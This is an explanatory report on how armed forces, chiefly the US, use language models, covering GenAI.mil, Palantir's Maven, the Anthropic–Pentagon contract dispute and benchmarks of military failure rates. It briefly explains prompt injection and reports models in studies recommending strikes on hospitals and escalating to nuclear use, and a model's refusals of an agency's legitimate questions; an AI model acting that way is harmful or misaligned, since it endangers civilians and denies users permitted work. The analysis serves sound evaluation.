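# Large language models in defence systems: the cost of error and the handling of controlled information

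## What are armed forces using language models for, and on which networks?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text by predicting what comes next. Armed forces use these models to draft memos, search regulations, condense reports and prepare plans, and commercial models now run inside the software the US military uses to find targets. The models sometimes produce false statements in confident prose, and in a military setting a false statement can get people killed, spread through an organisation of millions, or break something a mission depends on. The law also limits who may see much of the information that defence work needs, so a model outside the protected networks cannot legally be given that information, and a model inside them has usually not been trained on it.

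### How a model can be fluent and wrong

To train a language model, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next token, a word or fragment of one, in an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that govern its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Further training, often on people's ratings of sample answers, makes the model respond to questions and instructions. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

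No step in that loop checks whether a statement is true. Grammar, tone and format recur so often in the training text that the model reproduces them almost perfectly, but a particular fact, such as the number of working vehicles in one battalion last Tuesday, may never have appeared there. The model can still produce a typical answer to the question, a number in a tidy sentence, without having the fact. A fluent statement that is false, or that its sources do not support, is usually called a hallucination. Giving the model documents to work from makes hallucinations rarer but does not rule them out, because the model still produces its answer by prediction. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output of such systems as "convincing but not always correct".

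### Chatbot, agent, decision support, weapon

The same model can be used in very different systems, and the danger depends a good deal on what its output triggers. A chatbot returns its output to the person who typed the question, and nothing more happens until that person acts. An agent is a program that turns the model's output into actions, such as searching a database, running code, editing a file or sending a message. It feeds each result back to the model and continues, often without anyone approving each step. A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. A chatbot or an agent can serve as one, and so can software with no language model in it. A weapon applies force, and an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

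Suppliers try to distinguish advice from weapons in their public commitments and contracts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Palantir, which builds the Pentagon's main targeting platform, maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters story carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). On those terms, a language model in a targeting system counts as decision support even if the strike follows its recommendation within minutes.

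### Three networks

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, as the German broadcaster DW explains, and the military keeps separate networks for different levels of sensitivity. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries unclassified work such as email, personnel files, contracts and supply orders. Much of that is not public, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the government to safeguard. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, holds information up to the secret level, including many operational plans and orders. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, holds top-secret material, much of it intelligence that could expose a source or a method of collection. Data moves between these networks only by controlled transfer.

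Cloud services have a parallel scale, the Impact Levels, which appears in nearly every announcement about military AI. Impact Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data, including CUI. Impact Level 6 covers information up to secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as supporting "highly restricted data". Level 7 appears to be the top-secret tier that corresponds to JWICS, but this is an inference, because the department's own announcement of those deals does not name the network.

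"Controlled information" here means all information with legal limits on who may see it, whether CUI, export-controlled technical data or classified material. The systems approved to hold a given class of it form that class's protected boundary. An offline model runs without a connection to outside networks and has only the data that people carry in to it, though thousands of people may share it over a closed network. The Army's CamoGPT comes close to this. It cannot reach the web but can process secret information on SIPRNet, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, a page from a membership association.

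### Where things stand in December 2026

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a web portal for unclassified work. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened it on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. In an email reported by Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the portal was live on the desktops of "all military personnel, civilians and contractors", a group of more than 3 million people. On 31 August 2026 the department added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and ChatGPT Mil, a military edition of OpenAI's model. All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5.

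The portal replaced a mix of earlier tools, including an unclassified chatbot called NIPRGPT. About 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT before the department shut it down on 31 December 2025, according to SOAA. Some users complained that the older tools could do more than the portal.

Official counts of GenAI.mil's users have climbed quickly:

- In May 2026 the War Department put the figure at over 1.3 million people in five months.
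- By mid-June it was 1.5 million, in a statement by the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, that DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported.
- The Department of War (2026) later gave over 1.6 million for the first six months.
- In September came the newest figure, more than 2 million users in a single week, which Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed to a top department official.

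The September number counts people who used the portal in one week, while the May and six-month totals counted everyone who had ever logged on. If the September number is right, about two-thirds of the eligible workforce used the portal that week. None of the counts measures how much anyone relied on the answers.

The count of agents is harder to interpret. According to the War Department, staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them by May. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official with access to the portal complained in September that he could not build agents there, connect it to other software or use it inside his inbox. The official, who spoke anonymously, estimated that he could do as much in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems. Both accounts could be true if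 the department's count includes saved chatbots that have standing instructions but take no action in other systems. The department has not published a definition that would settle this.

Officials describe GenAI.mil as an office tool. The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the work ChatGPT Mil supports. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want the portal's models used for combat. OpenAI said this was partly because ChatGPT needs connectivity and a lot of computing power, neither of which is dependable at the front.

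Classified work runs on other systems. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to deploy their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The agreements alone do not show that the models are in use, but some plainly are. After a dispute with Anthropic over contract limits, the department began replacing the company's Claude models, on which its classified systems had depended. In September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department is still short of secure computing power. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior research official, explained that the department cannot train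 a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres.

### Maven

The most consequential of the classified systems is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control platform. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to label objects in drone footage with machine learning, and now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that computer-vision algorithms trained on millions of labelled images detect and classify objects. The screen then marks potential targets in yellow and friendly forces or no-strike zones in blue, and a recommender proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target.

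An image classifier, not a language model, performs the detection step in that sequence. The two fail in different ways, which matters for any argument that infers bombing errors from chatbot errors. The platform also includes language models. Michael said in September that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than either. His remarks do not establish which part of the targeting work the models perform.

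Use of Maven grew sharply during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Mazol put its users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. (Tom's Hardware reported only 20,000 active users in the spring, presumably by a narrower count.) Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, credited the platform with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The director of the agency that then ran Maven claimed the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Both figures come from officials promoting the system, and they don't show how many of the recommendations were correct.

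In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own protected line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He also moved it under Stanley's office. The Chief Digital and AI Office, as it was then called, has since become the Super Intelligence Office because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not reflect a technical advance. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website no longer listed officials below its top two and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven.

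There is less evidence from other countries. NATO, an alliance of more than thirty states, acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Broadband Breakfast reported that OpenAI lists cyber-defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Such partnerships do not necessarily involve armed forces.

### A ladder of uses

Ranked by how close the output comes to the use of force, the military uses of language models form a ladder with five rungs.

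1. Office drafting and lookup. Staff fill in travel forms, write correspondence and search policy. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on approved process documents to tell recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

2. Staff work on live data. This covers supply, maintenance, readiness, budgets and network defence. The head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force told the same conference audience that an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Maven itself now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, noted.

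3. Intelligence summaries. A model condenses many reports into a short account of what is happening. The task force's Spot Report Agent, made for the 2026 football World Cup, is a modest public example: it shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Like the cyber figure, this measures time saved and leaves accuracy out.

4. Planning. The model drafts courses of action or proposes how to divide up forces and supplies. An OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the US homeland, might use ChatGPT Mil for planning, resource allocation and disaster response.

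5. Target nomination. The system proposes a vehicle, a building or a person as a target for someone to approve. Maven works at this level, with the open question of how much of the job falls to its language models.

The rungs do not correspond exactly to networks. Staff do unclassified planning on GenAI.mil, and they use Maven for work on rungs as low as budgeting. Text produced by a model also moves up the rungs, as when an analyst's summary becomes a paragraph in a plan and the plan shapes where staff look for targets. Closeness to force is also only one measure of how much harm an error can do. GenAI.mil has about twenty times as many users as Maven, nearly all of them on the lower rungs, and a wrong figure for ammunition or spare parts can halt an operation without affecting a target list.

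## Why do many defence users call unreliable models unacceptable, and who disagrees?

The disagreement is about using language models to plan operations and nominate targets. Hardly anyone objects to using them to fill in travel forms. Critics argue that an error rate acceptable in office work is unacceptable when a single mistake may kill someone, because nobody can tell in advance which answer will be wrong. Supporters reply that officers also make mistakes and take longer, and that a force that waits for a flawless model may lose to one that didn't wait. A related dispute over whether the supplier or the customer decides what a model is fit for reached two American courts in 2026.

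### A small survey from 2024

There is little evidence of what practitioners think. Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models in Mission-Critical IT Governance*, surveyed 31 people who run, regulate or supply IT systems that national security depends on. They reached the respondents through Multitel, an Italian security company where one of the authors works. The group included people from Italian ministries, embassies, security agencies and the military, along with their suppliers. Twenty-six were in Europe and five in North America. The questions covered the governance of such systems, especially the analysis of risks to them, but not targeting or combat.

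The answers were more favourable than the word "unacceptable" suggests. All 31 respondents expected at least a moderate gain in efficiency, and nobody rated the models' current capabilities as poor. Thirteen were fairly or very confident that a model would handle sensitive or classified information securely, 13 were somewhat confident and 5 were only slightly confident. Nine agreed that integrating a model into existing risk analysis is easy, 7 disagreed and 15 were neutral. Eleven disagreed with the statement that integration raises no concerns, and 8 agreed with it.

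Respondents could tick several limitations and several concerns. The paper reports each as a share of all ticks, which makes the worries look rarer than they were. Converted back into ticks, the percentages come out like this:

| Limitation | Ticks | Concern | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory compliance | 15 | Privacy and data protection | 18 |
| Limited grasp of context and nuance | 14 | Accuracy and reliability | 15 |
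| Heavy computing requirements | 14 | Bias in the analysis | 13 |
| Opaque decision-making | 11 | Security vulnerabilities | 10 |
| Adversarial attacks | 10 | Integration and compatibility | 9 |

About half the group worried about accuracy, and a somewhat larger share worried about data. One respondent was confident only as long as nobody had to "rely exclusively on it". An earlier study by the same authors supports this caution, because a minor detail in a scenario led a model to invent a threat.

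These are early results from a neighbouring field, and they are weak evidence. Only 4 of the 31 respondents gave defence or security as their sector. Eight had no familiarity with language models, and 21 had never used one to analyse data or risk. According to Esposito and colleagues, all the respondents had in mind a model running on the organisation's own premises, which probably explains some of their confidence about classified data. The options for the efficiency question ranged from "no improvements" to "huge improvements", so nobody could answer that a model would make things worse.

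More recent testimony is mostly anecdotal. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, but also called the technology "not perfect". The claim that many defence users find the models unacceptable therefore rests more on written arguments from researchers, officers and one supplier than on any count of users.

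### Language as a way of giving orders

The Australian Army has published two of the more careful arguments. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone starts from how people instruct the models and says little about the models' factual errors.

In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer must spell out everything the machine needs. English and other natural languages evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, so they are inherently ambiguous and speakers leave a great deal to context. Freestone's example is the sentence "She didn't like those and we all know why." Two friends who share the context may find it clear, but an outsider cannot tell who she is, what she disliked or why. From the 1960s onward, programmers hoped to instruct computers in plain English, and they most often blamed ambiguity for their failure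 to do so.

Armies faced the same problem long before computers, and responded with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, brevity codes and readback, in which the receiver repeats an order to confirm it. These practices make English somewhat more like a programming language. A language model accepts unconstrained English again and fills the gaps with its best guess, which an agent then acts on. Freestone considers summarising, querying and translating relatively safe, but recommends against any task that involves a high level of trust or autonomous decisions. He adds that these systems would remain unsuited to high-stakes work even if they became as reliable as communication between people.

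The Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* also treats unreliability as a security problem. A model treats everything in its prompt as possible instruction, so an attacker can hide a sentence in a long document telling the model to ignore the rest. Someone who asks for a summary of that document may then get something quite different. Some researchers expect this attack, called prompt injection, to remain possible for as long as people instruct software in ordinary language. The centre still finds the Army a good fit for low-stakes querying and summarising, because the Army has a large archive, secure networks and standardised prose.

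One weakness in the case is that armies already give life-and-death orders to people in natural language. If a model understood orders as well as a lieutenant does, ambiguity alone could not justify trusting the lieutenant and refusing the model. The case needs some other difference between them. Accountability is a plausible one, and Freestone mentions the open legal question of who answers for an agent's actions. Another weakness is the boundary between low and high stakes. The centre's example of an attack involves a request for a summary, which is one of the uses it recommends, and a falsehood planted there can spread when the summary is put to higher-stakes use.

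The research centre's piece also dates from late 2024, and its remark that agents are far less reliable than their developers hoped is the part most likely to be out of date.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted riskier military uses than the Australian papers did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the defence department asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal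 autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic refused autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the military's expertise. On surveillance, the company argued mainly that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so reliability was not its only reason for keeping them.

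The department's reply was about authority. Hegseth had already ordered, in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the same month that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. In their public statements, the two sides were close on what Claude should do, but they disagreed about whether a contract should say so. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sides with the department, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that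 a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can count on.

Anthropic did not concede by the 27 February deadline. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation, that the model could "drift", and that the department would be running a "black box" under a hostile party's control.

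By then the two sides were using "reliable" in different senses. Anthropic meant that the model's output would be right, while the department meant that the model would do what its user ordered, when ordered. A model that refuses a request it is likely to get wrong is therefore more reliable in Anthropic's sense but less reliable in the department's.

Two courts have ruled on what is essentially the same record, with opposite results.

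On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. The statute at issue covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence of either. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and government lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

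On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority concluded that the company's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had prompted the order. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the main reasoning, which was that the department could reasonably fear that a refusal during combat would lead to deaths, because Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The majority held that the law required no hostile intent, but the dissenting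 judge disagreed.

The California order gives a milder account of both incidents. It describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently the same ones, and attributes them to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. According to the order, Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

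The majority's worry about unpredictability would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, as would two judges' remarks at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, one judge said "the model is still unpredictable" and the other called it "a fundamental black box".

Neither ruling decides whether any model is accurate enough for a weapon. The Washington judgment leaves the exclusion from defence supply chains in force, while the California injunction blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court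 to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### Does a human decision make the difference?

Anthropic's terms and the department's stated policy both rely heavily on the person who makes the final decision. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has criticised this reliance, arguing that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is also too unreliable for decision support.

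Whether her conclusion follows depends on how well the person who approves the output can catch its errors. If that person can't catch them, the two systems differ only by a click, and the same wrong answers lead to the same strikes.

Some model outputs are much easier to check than others. A clerk who asks a model which regulation covers a travel claim can read the regulation in a minute. A target nomination drawn from satellite images, radar and intercepts can only be properly checked by redoing much of the analysis, and there is little time for that. At Maven's claimed rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour, the military would need about 167 reviewers working at once to give each one ten minutes of attention. People also tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which researchers call automation bias.

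Khlaaf's argument is strong for fast targeting and weak for office lookup, and the work in between has to be judged task by task. It doesn't show that decision support is always as dangerous as autonomy, because a reviewer with independent information, enough time and real freedom to say no removes some errors, and an autonomous weapon has no such reviewer. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on the reviewer, including Anthropic, whose terms allowed intelligence analysis without limiting how close the results could come to a target list.

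### The case for adoption

The January strategy argues that delay has its own risks, which may be worse than those of fielding an imperfect system. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer writing in a personal capacity, explains the military reasoning behind this view. He draws on Colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed. Many commanders therefore prefer an 80 per cent solution now to a perfect one that arrives too late.

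If that's right, a critic who counts only the model's mistakes leaves out the deaths a slow staff may cause among its own troops while it checks.

The case for using these models also rests on human error. Perry notes that pressure to agree suppressed doubts during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that rank still silences people in planning sessions. A model could supply the opposing arguments that people might withhold for fear of harming their careers. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has cited American forces' misidentification of people in Afghanistan as an example of human error. If a machine would misidentify fewer people, keeping it out of the process would also lead to deaths, which critics have to account for.

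Perry would have commanders treat the models like junior lieutenants, capable but flawed and under constant evaluation, rather than simply trust them. He warns that "a flawed decision made instantaneously is still a flawed decision". He proposes scoring each model on character, competence and control, and finds some fitter for military work than others, but none perfect. He completed the paper in 2025, so the specific scores are out of date.

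This case has gaps. An officer who hands over an 80 per cent solution can usually say which fifth is missing, but a model's errors appear unmarked among its correct statements. The lieutenant comparison also assumes that a commander learns a subordinate's weaknesses over months of working together, but a supplier can replace a model overnight with one that fails in different places. And Perry's scores compare models only with one another, while the argument from human error requires a comparison between models and officers.

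### What a fair comparison would have to measure

Both camps appeal to human error, so it should be possible to say what evidence would count. A useful test would compare a team that has the model with a team that doesn't, giving both the same cases, information and deadline. The organisers would need to know the right answers. Testing a model against an analyst on the same questions is not enough, because almost nobody proposes to replace the analyst outright.

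Three quantities matter for each team. Let *e* be the share of decisions that contain an error, *m* the share of those errors that reviewers miss, and *c* the average harm that a missed error does. The expected harm per decision is then

*e* × *m* × *c*.

A hypothetical example shows why *e* alone can mislead. Suppose analysts err in 10 per cent of cases and their colleagues miss half of the errors, so five bad decisions in every hundred get through. Now suppose a model errs in only 6 per cent of cases but writes so smoothly that reviewers miss five out of six errors. Five bad decisions in every hundred still get through, despite the model's greater accuracy. If the team using the model also makes three times as many decisions a day, it lets through three times as many bad ones. The extra decisions may be worth having, but someone would need to provide evidence that they are.

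The errors also need sorting by kind, because a single accuracy score would count missing an enemy launcher and mistaking a family car for one as equal errors. The sample has to be large. Even 300 correct answers in a row would only show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 100. An error rate of 1 in 100 might be acceptable for summaries, but at the Iran campaign's reported 340 strikes a day, it would mean three or four mistaken strikes daily.

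The human error rate is probably harder to establish than the machine's. A count of people whom soldiers misidentified, or their share of all civilian casualties, is not an error rate. To calculate one, an investigator would also need to know how often the same soldiers identified someone correctly or rightly held fire, and armies have little reason to record decisions that went well. Without that information, a figure like Work's shows that people make terrible mistakes, but not that a machine would make fewer.

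Some of the tools for such a comparison already exist. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with people's. These tests, and published measurements of how often models go wrong on military tasks, provide values for *e* but much less information about *m*, which depends on how people perform when they are tired at the end of a shift.

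A good result in the comparison would not persuade everyone. Freestone rejects high-stakes use even at human-level reliability, and Anthropic would still object to mass surveillance if the model scored perfectly. A bad result would not resolve the department's complaint either, because its complaint is that it should be the one to decide whether to use a weak model. The comparison would answer most of the question for a planner or targeting officer who only wants to know whether the model improves the team's decisions.

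## How often do language models go wrong on military tasks?

Published failure rates run from under 1 per cent to over 98 per cent, depending on what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure. Failures include stating something false, answering the same question differently on a second try, recommending an unlawful or needlessly escalatory act, and refusing a legitimate request. A model that rarely fails in one of these ways may still fail often in another. In one benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing models), the three models that refused least often also broke the law of war most often.

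### False statements

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test of factual knowledge, and it covers the rules that soldiers must follow. Its 519 multiple-choice questions are drawn from the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Three commercial models drafted the questions from the exact wording of a rule, and people then checked that the wording supported the marked answer. One question is about how much force a unit may use in self-defence. The correct option allows more intense force than the attacker's, as long as its nature, duration and scope stay within what the situation requires. A tempting wrong option is that the force must strictly equal the attacker's.

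Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which got roughly one question in 22 wrong. Guessing at random among the three options would score about 33 per cent. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning, and they identified facts in a scenario more reliably than they weighed competing rules. Most of the models were old or small by May 2026, so current ones would probably score higher.

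In other ways the test is easier than real use. The right answer is among the choices, so the model only has to recognise it, whereas a user's open question gives no such help. The source documents are also public, so the models may well have seen them in training. Johns and colleagues noticed that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, which is hallucination in the strict sense. A multiple-choice score doesn't measure this, and a score of 95 per cent on doctrine doesn't show how often a model would misstate a figure when summarising a stack of reports.

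### Different answers to the same question

In October 2024 Shrivastava and colleagues found that models in a simulated military crisis changed their decisions when someone reworded the prompt, or merely ran it again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested for the same weakness on nuclear policy questions, collecting about 380,000 answers. The benchmark is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which builds planning software with language models for the Pentagon. Scale has a commercial interest in the subject, although the results are unfavourable to the technology.

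Two scholars of international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 that deal with escalation, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country being advised, shuffled the options each time, and ran each prompt five times on each of eight models.

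All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, at 25 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most, at 72 per cent. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement was higher on arms control (65 per cent) and on stopping another state's nuclear programme (63 per cent). It was almost total on whether a state should build nuclear weapons; the models nearly always advised against doing so.

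Seventy-eight per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer, so a staff officer who repeated the question might well have received different advice. An officer who asked only once would not see that the answers varied.

Some of the variation is harmless, because the benchmark has no answer key and sensible advisers can disagree in a close case. The researchers also ran every model at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and a lower value would probably have produced more agreement. But consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

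The country a model advised affected its answers more than repetition alone would explain. On average across the eight models, 31 per cent of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because real states have different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited. The effect of language is harder to justify. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese rather than English.

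### Unlawful recommendations

Legal errors are easier to mark, because the law of war provides standards to mark against. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real fighting since 1945, with names and places removed. In each scenario, the model played a tactical commander and drafted a plan. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. One of these principles, proportionality, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Three language models marked the plans against the checklists by majority vote. The compliance score is the share of legal tests that a model's plans passed.

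| Model | Compliance with the law of war | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small enough to run on a laptop, so units without a network connection could use them. They often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without acknowledging that the law protects them. The large closed models tended to make subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives conflicted. Across all nine models, disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent.

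To fit a model on small hardware, developers often compress it by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Li and colleagues found that compression to four bits per parameter cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. In the five models that can reason before answering, doing so raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because a model that writes out the legal limits is less likely to overlook them.

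The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested, which weakens the scoring. In a check on 27 scenarios, each judge disagreed with human experts on two to four, or 7 to 15 per cent. Claude's violation rate was 8 per cent, so the judging error may be as large as the rate being measured, and the order of the top few models is uncertain. Judging error is much too small to explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent.

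WARBENCH tests one plan at a time. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied longer exchanges by running 90 simulations of an air war. In each, one model played six fictional nations for 14 turns, and each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Llama 3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in 66.7 per cent of its runs. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent.

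Those rates are lower when counted per action. Six nations taking up to three actions each on 14 turns can take 252 actions in a run. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run and Gemini 0.90, or about 1.4 and 0.4 per cent of all actions if the nations used their full allowance. A model can therefore commit a war crime in most runs even if more than 98 per cent of its actions are lawful.

Drinkall also gave every civilian or dual-use target an estimated death toll based on past attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He acknowledges that his set-up may have encouraged violence, because half of the 30 options were strikes. He had no human players for comparison, and the models he tested are now old.

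### Escalation in simulated crises

Research on escalation goes back to January 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model in that study escalated early and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. All five models are obsolete, but tests of newer ones have not settled whether language models tend to escalate.

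In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation escalated an already extreme choice.

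GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

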